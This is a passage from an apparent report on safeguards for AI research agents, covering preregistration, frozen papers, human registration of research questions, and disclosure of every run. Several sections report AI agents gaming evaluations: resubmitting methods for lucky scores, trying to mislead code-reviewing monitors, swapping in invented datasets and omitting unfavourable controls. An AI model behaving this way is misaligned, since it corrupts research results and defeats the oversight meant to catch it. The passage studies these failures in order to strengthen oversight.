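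Agents may also respond to pressure by planning less. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told two coding agents to pick, from several defensible analyses, the result closest to the hypothesis. One agent quoted a decision rule from its plan in 10 of 20 conclusions without this instruction and in 2 of 20 with it. The other agent did not loosen its significance threshold in any of its 20 runs, and it reported significant support for the hypothesis less often with the instruction than without it. So an organisation that wants plans should require them and store them where the agent can't change them, rather than rely on the agent to plan unprompted.

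### Registering for the next model

If an agent can run any analysis before registering it, the registered plan needs to depend on something that doesn't exist yet. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose using the next language model. Their four-step protocol is for studies in which a model produces the data, for example by sorting texts into categories.

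1. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, trying as many versions as he or she likes.
2. The researcher registers the final procedure, along with a rule that determines which future models are eligible.
3. The researcher waits until a developer releases the first eligible model.
4. The researcher runs the registered procedure on that model and reports the result.

The eligibility rule must be precise enough for an outsider to apply. It names the model families and can set limits such as a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score. It also covers what happens if the new model gives too many unusable answers, or if a developer launches a new family. Without these details, a researcher who disliked the first result could declare the model unsuitable and wait for another.

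Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two tasks in which there was nothing to find. In the first, models had to say whether each of 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 was human or AI-generated. The reviews predate public access to capable language models, so the correct share of AI-generated reviews was zero. In the second, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The researchers did not select days around any diet, and the later day had fewer calories about half the time.

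They ran both tasks on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, using 11 configurations. A configuration is a particular combination of prompt, randomness settings and format. Some were neutral, while others leaned towards an answer, such as a prompt that described polished writing as a possible sign of AI. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, or chose the later day as lower in calories in at least 53% of pairs. The protocol blocked the hack if the same configuration failed to reach the threshold on the next model released. The main measure was therefore:

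mitigation rate = hacks that failed on the next model / all hacks that had a next model to test

| Test | Hacks | Blocked on the next model | Mitigation rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9% | 53.5% to 87.5% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 72.7% | 58.2% to 83.7% |
| Preregistered test, both tasks | 7 | 6 | 85.7% | about 49% to 97% |

Thomas and colleagues followed their own advice by registering their experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before xAI released the first eligible model, Grok 4.20. Of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model, only one worked on Grok 4.20. The interval for this result uses the same formula as the other two, and it is wide because there were only seven cases.

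Some hacks did carry over. With one prompt that contained ten reviews at a time, Claude Opus 4.6 labelled 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, and the next model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled 13%. The model after that, from Google, labelled none. Thomas and colleagues also considered a cunning researcher who registers the configuration with the strongest effect on the current model, or the one that has worked most often so far. The protocol still blocked at least 60% of these hacks. With models from a single developer, it blocked at least half, though some of these groups were small.

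The mitigation rates look less impressive when compared with chance. In the published results, 23 of the 197 usable combinations of model and configuration were hacks in the review task, or about 12%. If success on one model were unrelated to success on the next, about 88% of hacks would fail to carry over. Only 74% did, so hacks in this task carried over more often than chance would predict. In the food task, 44 of 184 combinations were hacks, so chance would produce a mitigation rate of about 76%, close to the observed 73%. A model that guessed at random would reach 53% on 100 pairs about three times in ten, so many of these hacks may have been noise. Thomas and colleagues chose this low threshold to make small shifts visible, and note that a conventional test would require 59%.

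The protocol still offers some protection, but this suggests that much of it comes from having to commit to a single configuration. Thomas and colleagues make a similar point about a researcher who registers nothing and waits for a newer model. That researcher could search through configurations on the new model too, and four of the six models released after the registration had at least one that worked.

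To check that the protocol did not block real effects, Thomas and colleagues resampled the food diaries so that the later day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. Measurements with the next model confirmed these effects about as often as repeat measurements with the same model did.

### Which studies can wait for a model

The protocol suits studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument to classify documents, code interviews, or grade another system's answers. It also suits studies of how language models behave in general, such as whether they show anchoring. In both cases, the new model produces data that nobody could have seen when the researcher filed the plan.

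Rerunning the registered code with a newer model doesn't suit a study whose results come from ordinary code and an existing dataset, because the newer model would get the same answer that the old one already had. Fujimura's agent, for instance, analysed satellite data that anyone could download. Such a study needs unseen data. The agent could register an analysis of next year's satellite images, or a person could keep part of the dataset where the agent can't read it.

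The protocol is also a poor fit for claims about one particular model. A test on a model's successor doesn't settle whether the model a developer is about to deploy deceives its users. Thomas and colleagues tested only tasks with two possible answers and 100 items each, so it is unclear how well the protocol works for free-form text or more complicated statistics.

For a researcher who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026, the median wait for the next eligible model would have been 10.3 days and the mean 14.5 days. The longest gap was 49 days, over the winter. These waits are short by human standards but long for an agent that finishes a paper in about eleven and a half hours, though the agent can work on other studies in the meantime. At the mean delay, an organisation that registered 1,000 studies a week would have about 2,070 of them waiting at any moment. A new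 model would produce the data for all the waiting studies that accepted it, so any error peculiar to that model could affect hundreds of results at once.

### Papers frozen before training

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner at Anthropic reported a version of registration that agents carry out themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, agents looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in all, far more than people could have checked by rerunning them.

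Before training a model, the agent had to write a short paper without results. The paper explained why the method should work, cited at least five earlier works, gave the mathematical objective, and described the data and the training settings. The system then froze the paper under an identifier that nobody could alter, so the agent could not rewrite its reasons after seeing the score. Once the result was known, the system published it with the same text.

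One AI monitor read the code to check for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model. Another compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the paper left out a detail needed to repeat the run. Approval covered only that exact version of the code, so the agent needed a new approval after any change. A separate evaluator scored only approved code.

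The frozen paper contains only part of an analysis plan because people had already fixed the rest: the benchmarks, the formula for the overall score, the rule that disqualified methods for damaging general abilities, and the time limit. The agent therefore can't choose a measure that favors its method, as it could if it wrote the whole plan itself. This arrangement works only where people can specify a good measure in advance.

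The papers were also not entirely free of results, because agents could see a leaderboard of earlier methods' scores on the same benchmarks and drew on it when writing each new paper. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the winning score is too high because it is the best of roughly 150. To guard against this, they also tested the leading method on a benchmark the agents never saw, where it beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours. That result is much better evidence that the improvements were real than the frozen papers are.

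Checking only a frozen paper can miss the kind of cheating that Chen and colleagues found. After the runs, they used AI models to search the agents' records and confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to get a better score through random variation. The method's description can be accurate each time, so a checker needs a record of every run to see how often the agent tried. Eight cases involved attempts to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden step. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and that others might.

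### A thousand registered studies

*Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) cites survey evidence that human researchers mostly recommend preregistration but report that it adds stress and makes projects longer. Neither drawback matters much when agents write the plans. The remaining work for humans is checking that the studies followed the plans.

The team described earlier has 40 hours a week to oversee 1,000 studies. If people spent 20 minutes comparing each paper with its plan, they would need 333 hours, the work of more than eight full-time people. Instead, software could freeze the plans, a model could compare them with the code and final papers, and people could spend half an hour on each study the model flags. If it flagged 2.4% of studies, the share in which Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating, the team would spend 12 hours examining 24 studies. It could spend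 another four hours on a random sample of the rest. The total would rise from 16 hours to 28 at 2,000 studies a week, and to the full 40 at 3,000.

This is a large improvement, and better checking models might reduce false alarms further. The calculation assumes that the model catches most of the departures that matter, and the random sample would test that assumption only roughly. Still, automated registration of the analysis would take less human time across a thousand studies than many other safeguards.

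Registering the analysis protects the inference from data to conclusion. That helps with the agenda in one respect, because people who decide what to fund are less likely to follow a false lead. But it doesn't restrict the choice of question. Among the methods for reducing sycophancy that Chen and colleagues collected, 98% relied on the same basic approach, and each had its own frozen paper. The team's 1,000 registered studies could be just as lopsided. The team could count the topics in the register before the agents used any computing time, but an analysis plan doesn't require anyone to approve the question.

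## Human registration of the questions

Under this safeguard, a person must register a study's question before the study starts. Registration determines whether the agent should ask the question at all, which an analysis plan does not, so it affects the research agenda more directly. People's control over the agenda depends on what they register and whether they can do more than approve or reject a question.

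### Studies, batches and charters

A person can register questions at three levels. At the most detailed level, he or she reads a proposal for each study. One level up, the person registers a batch of studies that ask the same question of different places or datasets, such as whether a flood model works in each of 50 river basins. At the broadest level, the person writes a programme charter, which states the aims, the exclusions and each direction's share of the budget. An environment agency's charter might say:

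- Aims: reduce flood damage and track the loss of wetlands.
- Exclusions: no study of an area that someone has surveyed in the past five years.
- Shares of computing time: 50% for flood defence, 30% for wetlands, and 20% for other questions that serve the aims.

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) provides the best available figure for how long it takes to judge a proposal. The model-written ideas averaged 1,186 words, and the 79 paid expert reviewers took about 32 minutes per review. At that pace, 1,000 proposals take 528 hours, and a team with 40 hours a week can judge 76. Reading one proposal at an ordinary 240 words a minute takes five minutes, so the team can't even read them all if it receives more than about 490 a week. The reviewers also wrote a couple of hundred words about each idea, so a decision without written comments might be faster, but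 a team that receives 1,000 proposals a week has only 2.4 minutes for each, less than half the time needed to read one.

Suppose the team spends 32 minutes on the shared question for each batch of 50 proposals and reads five of the proposals at random. Twenty batches then take 19 hours. The sample is meant to catch studies that don't belong in the batch. If 20 of the 50 are about a different question, the team has a 93% chance of drawing at least one of them, but if only five are, the chance is 42%.

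If a charter sets each research direction's share of spending, software can assign each study to a direction and block new studies when that direction's share runs out. Suppose the team spends two hours a week comparing actual spending with the charter, two hours checking 60 of the software's assignments, and an hour on borderline cases. Only the time spent on borderline cases would grow with research output.

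| What people register | Hours a week for 1,000 studies | Hours a week for 2,000 studies | When approval becomes a formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each study | 528 | 1,057 | Above about 76 studies a week |
| Batches of 50 | 19 | 38 | Above about 2,100 studies a week, or sooner if agents decide what goes in a batch |
| A charter | 5 | 6 | When nobody enforces the exclusions and shares |

The charter takes the least human effort but leaves the most to the agents, which choose every question within each direction. Fujimura set the research area in a sentence or two, which worked like a charter with an aim but no budget shares. The chosen studies clustered on satellite embeddings, and his limit on any one technology applied only to the candidates, not to the studies the agent ran. A charter meant to prevent this narrowing needs to limit what the agents run, and perhaps to limit data sources and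 methods as well as topics.

### How people approve what a machine recommends

People who check a machine's recommendations often adopt its errors. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%. The radiologists were trained and the task was familiar to them, and the correct answer did not depend on anyone's priorities.

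That experiment didn't test the effect of volume, but a case from health insurance suggests what it can be. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims over two months, after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process. If the figure is right, the doctors had full formal authority over the claims but no time to examine them.

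Neither case concerns research questions, and there seems to be no experiment on how people approve agents' research proposals under time pressure. They could do worse than the radiologists did, because nothing like a missed tumour would alert them that they had approved a bad question.

### Judging ideas before anyone carries them out

More time per proposal would help less than it seems, because experts are poor at judging ideas in advance. Si and colleagues had 49 natural language processing researchers each write an idea for a new way of prompting language models. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics, and a language model rewrote all the ideas in one style to hide who had written them. Reviewers rated the agent's ideas more novel than the experts', at 5.64 out of 10 against 4.84. The overall scores were close, at 4.85 for the agent's ideas and 4.68 for the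 experts'.

The reviewers barely agreed with one another. Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each idea into two groups, used one group's scores to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other group sorted those ideas the same way. The groups agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement on the same measure was 71.9% for finished papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers' overall scores also correlated with how exciting an idea seemed, but had almost no correlation with how feasible it looked.

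A second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), tested what happened when people carried out the ideas. It randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea written by either an expert or the agent. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

| Average score out of 10 | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | Agent's ideas, before | Agent's ideas, after |
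|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After execution, scores for the agent's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on every measure. The agent's final scores were also lower, but with only 43 projects this difference could be due to chance. Scores before and after execution were only weakly related, and the agent's more exciting ideas tended to make less exciting papers.

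This is partly because reviewers of a proposal tend to assume the method will work. Once they saw results, they noticed weak comparisons, heavy computing requirements and small improvements. Some of the agent's proposals were also too ambitious for a three-month project. In one, native speakers and cultural experts were to rate a model's answers, which excited reviewers, but the person who carried it out had to use a language model as the judge. Six of the agent's ideas lost a human evaluation this way, and none of the experts' ideas did. The gap remained when Si and colleagues left those six out.

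These results come from one narrow field and a 2024 model, so a current model's ideas might hold up better. AI reviewers gave the research questions in Fujimura's five papers average ratings of 3.2 and 3.4 out of 5. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) examines whether model-written ideas as a whole are distributed like the ideas in human papers, a question that matters more for agendas.

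The weak predictions are a reason not to spend human hours estimating which proposals will succeed. They are a much weaker reason to oppose human registration itself, because a person can know that the agency has enough wetland studies without predicting how the next one will turn out. But a supervisor who approves whatever looks most exciting would have favoured the agent's ideas over the experts' because of an advantage that later disappeared.

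### Why approving is weaker than choosing

A supervisor who can only approve or refuse is limited to what the agents propose. Suppose 80% of their proposals concern wetlands, and she wants 30%. If she refuses one proposal in ten for poor quality, wetlands will still make up about 80% of the studies. To reach 30% out of 1,000 proposals, she would have to refuse 714 of the 800 on wetlands, most of them sound, and only 286 studies would remain. To approve 1,000 studies in the mix she wants, she would need 3,500 proposals from the agents.

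What happens if she refuses also affects what she will accept. In 1978 the political economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this situation in what was later called the agenda-setter model. In one of their cases, a school board proposes a budget to voters, who can accept it or fall back on an amount fixed in advance. The voters accept any budget they like at least as much as the fallback, so the board can pick whichever of those budgets it likes best.

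Suppose the scale is the number of hours in every ten that agents spend on wetlands. The supervisor's ideal is 3. If she refuses the agent's plan, last month's allocation of 8 continues. The agent proposes 7, which is what its habits lead it to produce. She accepts a proposal *x* if it is at least as close to her ideal as the fallback *q*:

|*x* − 3| ≤ |*q* − 3|

The supervisor accepts the proposal because it is 4 away from her ideal and the fallback is 5 away. This is her best available choice, but it gives the agent exactly the allocation it favours. In Aghion and Tirole's account of formal and real authority, a superior loses control because she lacks information. Here the supervisor understands the proposal perfectly but still ends up with more than twice as much wetland research as she wants.

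### Giving the supervisor more than a veto

A better fallback would help the supervisor without taking more of her time. The results below compare different fallbacks in two versions. In one, the agent knows her ideal and offers the plan closest to 7 that she will accept. In the other, it proposes 7 regardless.

| Hours on wetlands if she refuses | Plans she accepts | Result if the agent adapts | Result if it always proposes 7 |
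|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 to 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 1 to 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 only | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 to 6 | 6 | 0 |

A very low fallback is also bad for her. If refusing the plan means no wetland research at all, she will accept as many as 6 hours. Romer and Rosenthal made this point about school budgets, where a board that wants to spend a lot benefits from an unacceptably small fallback. Leaving the agents idle is a similar threat, because a manager whose expensive computers sit unused has a reason to approve almost anything. A better rule would use the computing time from a refused plan for a reserve list of questions that people have already chosen.

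The right to amend is stronger still, because the supervisor can change 7 to 3. This is easy with a budget share but much harder with a single study, where she would have to know enough to write a better question. An adviser who can criticise but not amend has less influence. Fujimura's rules partly explain why his critic model never changed the agent's choice of question. The agent could rescore a candidate question in response to criticism, but the rules barred it from adopting or rejecting a candidate because of the critic's own rankings or suggested topics.

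Another remedy is to put human-written options on the list. If someone adds a plan with 4 hours on wetlands, the supervisor will choose it over one with 7. An agent that adapts would then have to offer a plan at least as close to her ideal, so the human option serves as a better fallback even if she never picks it. Writing these options takes time. The experts in the first study by Si and colleagues took an average of 5.5 hours per idea, so a team with 40 hours a week could write about seven. They also ranked these ideas, on average, only in the top 43% of their own past ideas, and most had thought of them on the spot.

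Human-written questions can also lose for bad reasons, since the reviewers found the agent's ideas more exciting than they turned out to be. An organisation could reserve part of its budget for human-written questions so that they don't have to compete on first impressions. It could also have people write their list before they see the agent's. Heidari and Mohseni similarly recommend that researchers interpret results before seeing an AI's interpretation, because seeing it first anchors their own.

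The supervisor could also look at the candidates the agent discarded, and some evidence suggests that this changes which ideas get picked. In a study by Si and colleagues, one of the researchers chose 49 ideas from the agent's full output, and only 17 of them were also among the agent's own top choices. Reviewers gave the researcher's selection an average overall score of 5.34, compared with 4.85 for the agent's. The selection was one person's judgment, and the reviewers scored the ideas before anyone carried them out.

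The ideas an agent discards offer less choice than their number suggests. When Si and colleagues had an agent write 4,000 short ideas on each topic, only about 200 were distinct. Using more models helps a little. Bisht and colleagues calculated the effective number of different hypotheses in sets proposed for extending published papers. For materials papers, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to 2.9 different ones, and ten from ten models amounted to 3.6. For biology papers, the number rose from 2.6 to 3.1.

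Nobody could read all the discarded questions at machine volume either. Fujimura's agent wrote about 15 candidates per study, so 1,000 studies a week would produce 15,400. Reading the titles alone would take 43 hours at ten seconds each. A summary of why agents discarded the questions would be more useful. If agents drop hundreds of flood questions because an archive requires permission, someone can ask for permission, which changes the agenda without anyone refusing a study.

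### Questions from people or a register for agents

Branas and Levine (2026), in *AI and authorship*, argue that people should originate the research question and make the final judgment of the evidence, and that human approval at the end of a process largely directed by machines is not enough. They reason that science corrects itself because many people work independently, and that researchers who rely on similar models trained on similar data will produce more similar work. Models trained on past research would then lead to increasingly derivative questions.

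The duplicates among the 4,000 ideas lend this worry some support. But it isn't clear that questions from agents must be derivative, and Branas and Levine's distinction is hard to apply. They allow AI to generate hypotheses and find gaps in the literature, but not to generate ideas or seed research questions. An agent that reports a gap has already come close to suggesting a question. Heidari and Mohseni would instead let agents propose questions and researchers choose among them, within priorities set by the people affected by the research. They also accept that people can delegate many routine choices, much as legislatures save full debate for important decisions.

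Having humans write every question may be more practical than it sounds. A team that writes seven questions a week could keep 1,000 studies going if each question supported about 140 of them. This suits work such as testing a flood model in many river basins, but not exploratory work, where each study may raise a question that nobody could have written beforehand.

Bisht and colleagues propose almost the opposite arrangement, in which agents register their own hypotheses. Before any simulation or automated laboratory test, the agent's software would send the hypothesis to a public repository in a machine-readable format. Registration would take researchers almost no time, and because it would be built in, they could skip it only deliberately. The repository would also record hypotheses that failed. Developers could train later models on these failures and reward those models for proposing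 hypotheses that differ from the ones already registered. Bisht and colleagues acknowledge that it would be difficult to get the whole community to agree on a central repository and use it.

Branas and Levine's rule would keep people writing the questions and preserve some of the independence that comes from their different interests. A repository would record what the agents asked, so people could notice a shift towards wetlands within days, but it wouldn't stop the shift because no person has to approve an entry. Training models for variety wouldn't put people in charge either, because the agents could still pursue a varied agenda that nobody chose.

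The repository is more useful when people write the charter, because they then set the research directions and can check the register to see whether agents are keeping to them. Each agent registers its question under one of the charter's headings, and the software blocks new studies under a heading once that heading has used up its share of the budget. The system is weakest when a study fits more than one heading. A study of how wetlands hold back floodwater could reasonably go under flood defence or wetlands, and an agent that always files such studies under flood defence could spend most of the flood defence budget on wetlands.

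## Disclosure of every run

A register of questions shows what the agents set out to study, but not how many attempts they made before one worked. An agent can run a study with twenty different settings and write up only the best result, and readers of the paper alone can't tell. If an organisation discloses every run, readers can count the attempts and compare the reported run with the others.

### What hidden runs do to a result

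Suppose an agent runs *N* independent tests of treatments that do nothing, each with a significance threshold of *α*. Each test avoids a false positive with probability 1 − *α*, so the chance of at least one false positive is:

1 − (1 − *α*)^*N*

With 20 tests at the usual 5% threshold, this comes to 64%.

Scores behave similarly. If *N* methods are equally good but each measured score includes some random error, the method with the best score is the one with the most favorable error. The table gives the average size of that error in standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of the error in one score), assuming the errors are independent and normally distributed.

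| Number of runs | Chance of at least one false positive at 5% | Average luck in the best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 standard errors |
| 5 | 23% | 1.2 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.9 |
| 150 | over 99.9% | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 3.2 |

Hidden runs can also shift effort from one research direction to another. Suppose two directions are equally worthless, and agents make 200 runs in the first and 20 in the second. The best result will look about 2.7 standard errors better than no effect in the first direction and 1.9 in the second. A manager who sees only these two results has a reason to give the first direction more runs, which will make its best result look even better.

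What agents read could add to the problem. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) warns that AI research systems search a literature of mostly positive results, and can test thousands of hypotheses before anyone corrects the errors in it. This is a warning, not a measurement, but it fits the arithmetic of selective reporting. An agent that finds one published success and none of the nineteen failures behind it will tend to propose more work like it.

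### The best of 150 methods

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents' top score is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150. Each score is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect one that a method closed. If every score had a standard error of 3 percentage points and all 150 methods were equally good, the top-scoring method would look about 8 points better than it was.

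The methods were not equally good, which makes the bias smaller. If the methods' true quality has a standard deviation of *τ* and the measurement error has one of *σ*, then the average luck in the winning score is:

2.6 × *σ*² / √(*σ*² + *τ*²)

If *σ* is 3 points and *τ* is 9, both invented values, the winner's score is only about 2.5 points too high, because it probably won mostly on merit. Chen and colleagues report that scores climbed steadily over each run, so real differences in quality probably mattered more than luck.

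The bias also affects Chen and colleagues' comparison of agents with people. They collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the ten kinds of bad behaviour, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. With about four human ideas for each kind, luck inflates the top score by about one standard error if the ideas are equally good, compared with 2.6 for the best of 150. The safety researchers also had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing a score, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

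### Correcting for the number of runs

A reader who knows *N* can correct for it. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each has to meet a threshold of 0.25% instead of 5%, which brings the chance of any false positive back to just under 5%. For scores, the reader can subtract the gain expected from luck or ask for a new measurement of the best-scoring run.

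A new measurement works even if nobody knows *N*, but only if the new data played no part in choosing the winner. Chen and colleagues used the benchmark they had hidden from the agents to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so it could no longer give an unbiased score for the method they chose. To get an unbiased score, they used Petri, a set of simulated conversations in which another model tries to provoke bad behaviour, because they had not used its results to select anything. *BRIDGE* (2026), which describes a gate for approving model updates, lists several statistical methods based on the same idea, including cross-fitting, which separates the data used for choosing from the data used for judging.

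The corrections are harder when runs depend on one another. If all runs share a fraction *ρ* of their error variance, perhaps because they use the same flawed test set, the expected luck is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). When they share half the variance, 150 runs produce about as much luck as 20 independent ones, so a Bonferroni correction for 150 would be too strict. The shared error still affects every run, and it can't be detected from the number of runs.

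*N* can also be too small when runs depend on earlier results. Chen and colleagues' agents read the leaderboard before each proposal and extended the code of methods that had scored well. An agent that stops after one success may have run only one test, but it would have tried others if that one had failed. To judge how freely the agent searched, a reader needs to know the total number of runs, their order, and which earlier run each one built on.

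The search for cheating in these experiments depended on such records. Chen and colleagues excluded the 39 methods in which they confirmed cheating. Besides the resubmissions and the attempts to mislead the reviewer, ten cases involved training data that copied a benchmark's format. A few cases involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard. It was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked, and its paper alone would not have revealed this.

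### Two automated research systems under test

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist. So that the systems couldn't rely on remembered answers, they invented a task in which a model must work out whether a row of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. They then looked for four failures.

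To test whether the systems would choose easy benchmarks, Luo and colleagues had each one pick four of 20 datasets whose difficulty they had disguised. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice. The AI Scientist spread its choices fairly evenly until it was given the best existing score for each dataset, after which the share of easy datasets rose from 18% to 47%.

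Another was leakage, where a system trains on the data meant for its final test. Luo and colleagues randomly mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test items, so a legitimate method should score no more than about 80% or 70%. Neither system peeked at the test data, although Kasirzadeh (2025) said that they did in a short talk, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*. But in five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist replaced the dataset with a smaller or invented one and scored above the expected maximum, reaching 100% three times. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two runs, and neither paper mentioned them.

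Luo and colleagues also gave the systems two equally valid measures of accuracy to report, and arranged the errors so that results looked better on one than on the other. Neither system seemed to pick the flattering measure. In all 20 runs where the instructions listed one particular measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure. When the order was reversed, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist used neither measure in about 40% of its runs and substituted its own.

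The fourth failure, post-hoc selection, is the one that hidden runs make possible. Each system scores its completed experiments internally to choose which to build on or report. Luo and colleagues gave this scoring step five experiments ranked from best to worst on the training and validation data, which researchers may properly use to choose a method. They then reversed only the test scores, which should not affect the choice. Agent Laboratory chose the top-ranked experiment 78.5% of the time before the reversal and 43.5% after it. The AI Scientist's rate fell from 82% to 31.5%, and it chose the worst-ranked experiment 49% of the time, which it had never done before the reversal. A paper from either system would present the chosen experiment without the other four.

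Luo and colleagues then tested how well a language model could detect these failures. For each failure, they assembled 200 projects, half of them flawed. The model judged each project first from the paper alone, then from the paper, logs and code.

| Failure | Correct verdicts, paper alone | Correct verdicts, with logs and code | Flawed projects caught, paper alone | Flawed projects caught, with logs and code |
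|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 67% | 87% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 47% | 83% |
| Misuse of measures | 49.0% | 73.5% | 42% | 76% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 32% | 67% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 47% | 78% |

With only the paper, the model did about as well as chance. It did much better with the logs and code, but still missed a third of the post-hoc selection and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. Luo and colleagues inserted some of the flaws by hand, including the data leakage, and these may be easier to find than flaws an agent produces by itself.

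There seems to be no published retest on the systems of 2026, which use much stronger models. One recent case comes from the last study in Fujimura's runs, on matching wetlands with similar water levels. As a planned control, the agent shuffled the satellite embeddings. The shuffled data improved the matching about as much as the real data did, but the draft's abstract reported the improvement without saying so, which broke a rule the agent had written before it saw the results. The reviewing model, which had the plans and records, caught the omission, and the final paper withdrew the claim.

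### Twenty-seven private variants

Companies that build AI models have had the same opportunity to hide runs. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta privately tested 27 model variants there shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models. Developers could see all their scores but did not have to publish them. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard.

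To see how much noise a developer could exploit, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer benefits from such noise when it picks the best of many scores. The margins were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. If Meta's 27 variants had been equally good and measured with the same precision, the best would have scored about 22 points too high on average.

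The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing and reported gains of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and 50 points from 20 in another. Arena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. In its critique, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena argues that the simulation mixed lucky variants with ones that really were better, and that helping developers find a better model is part of a leaderboard's job. The objection is fair, and Arena's estimate seems more reliable because it started from real votes. Arena also points out that fresh votes gradually remove the luck from the winner's score.

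However, fresh votes do not reveal the other 26 variants. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, but does not require anyone to publish the number of variants. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently and limit each developer to a few variants at a time, such as three. Their proposal would correct the winner's score and also let other researchers see which approaches had failed.

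### What makes a disclosure mandate work

Medicine has the longest experience with compulsory disclosure. A US law of 2007 and a later rule require sponsors of many trials to register them within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, and to post results within a year of collecting the main data. The US drug regulator, the FDA (2026), found no results for 29.6% of the trials very likely subject to the requirement. It wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, asking them to comply voluntarily. Citeline, a company that sells trial data, says some may have had permission to report late.

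Compliance is much better where the sponsor needs something from the regulator. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* covers trials behind approved psychiatric and neurological drugs. Sponsors registered and reported all 41 trials that fell under the US law, mostly within 30 days of the drug's approval. Of 101 earlier trials, they had registered 64% and reported 10%. By contrast, *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that about 90% of the universities' overdue trials had no results on the US register as of 2020. The US law applied to only four of them.

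These groups differ in more than their incentives, since a drug company has more staff for paperwork than a university. But the pattern suggests that an organisation should require a record before giving agents something they need. If the software that allocates computing time creates an entry before it starts a run, an agent can't get computing time for an unrecorded run.

Exemptions and status labels weaken a disclosure mandate. The US law exempts the earliest drug trials, and most of the roughly 500,000 studies on the register fall outside it, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. Some researchers have reportedly left finished trials marked as "ongoing" to avoid posting their results. Agents' runs could similarly be labelled as pilots or debugging tests, and a rule that exempted such runs would leave out many of the attempts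 a reader needs to count.

Registration also does not stop researchers from changing what they report. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, a review of earlier studies, found that the main outcome in the paper differed from the registered one in a median of 31% of trials. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* found a similar rate, and the trials with changed outcomes reported larger effects. *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* found that researchers had switched the main outcome in 23 of 101 trials, and that none of the 23 articles mentioned the switch. All these switches could be found by comparing the register with the papers, but journals evidently had not done so.

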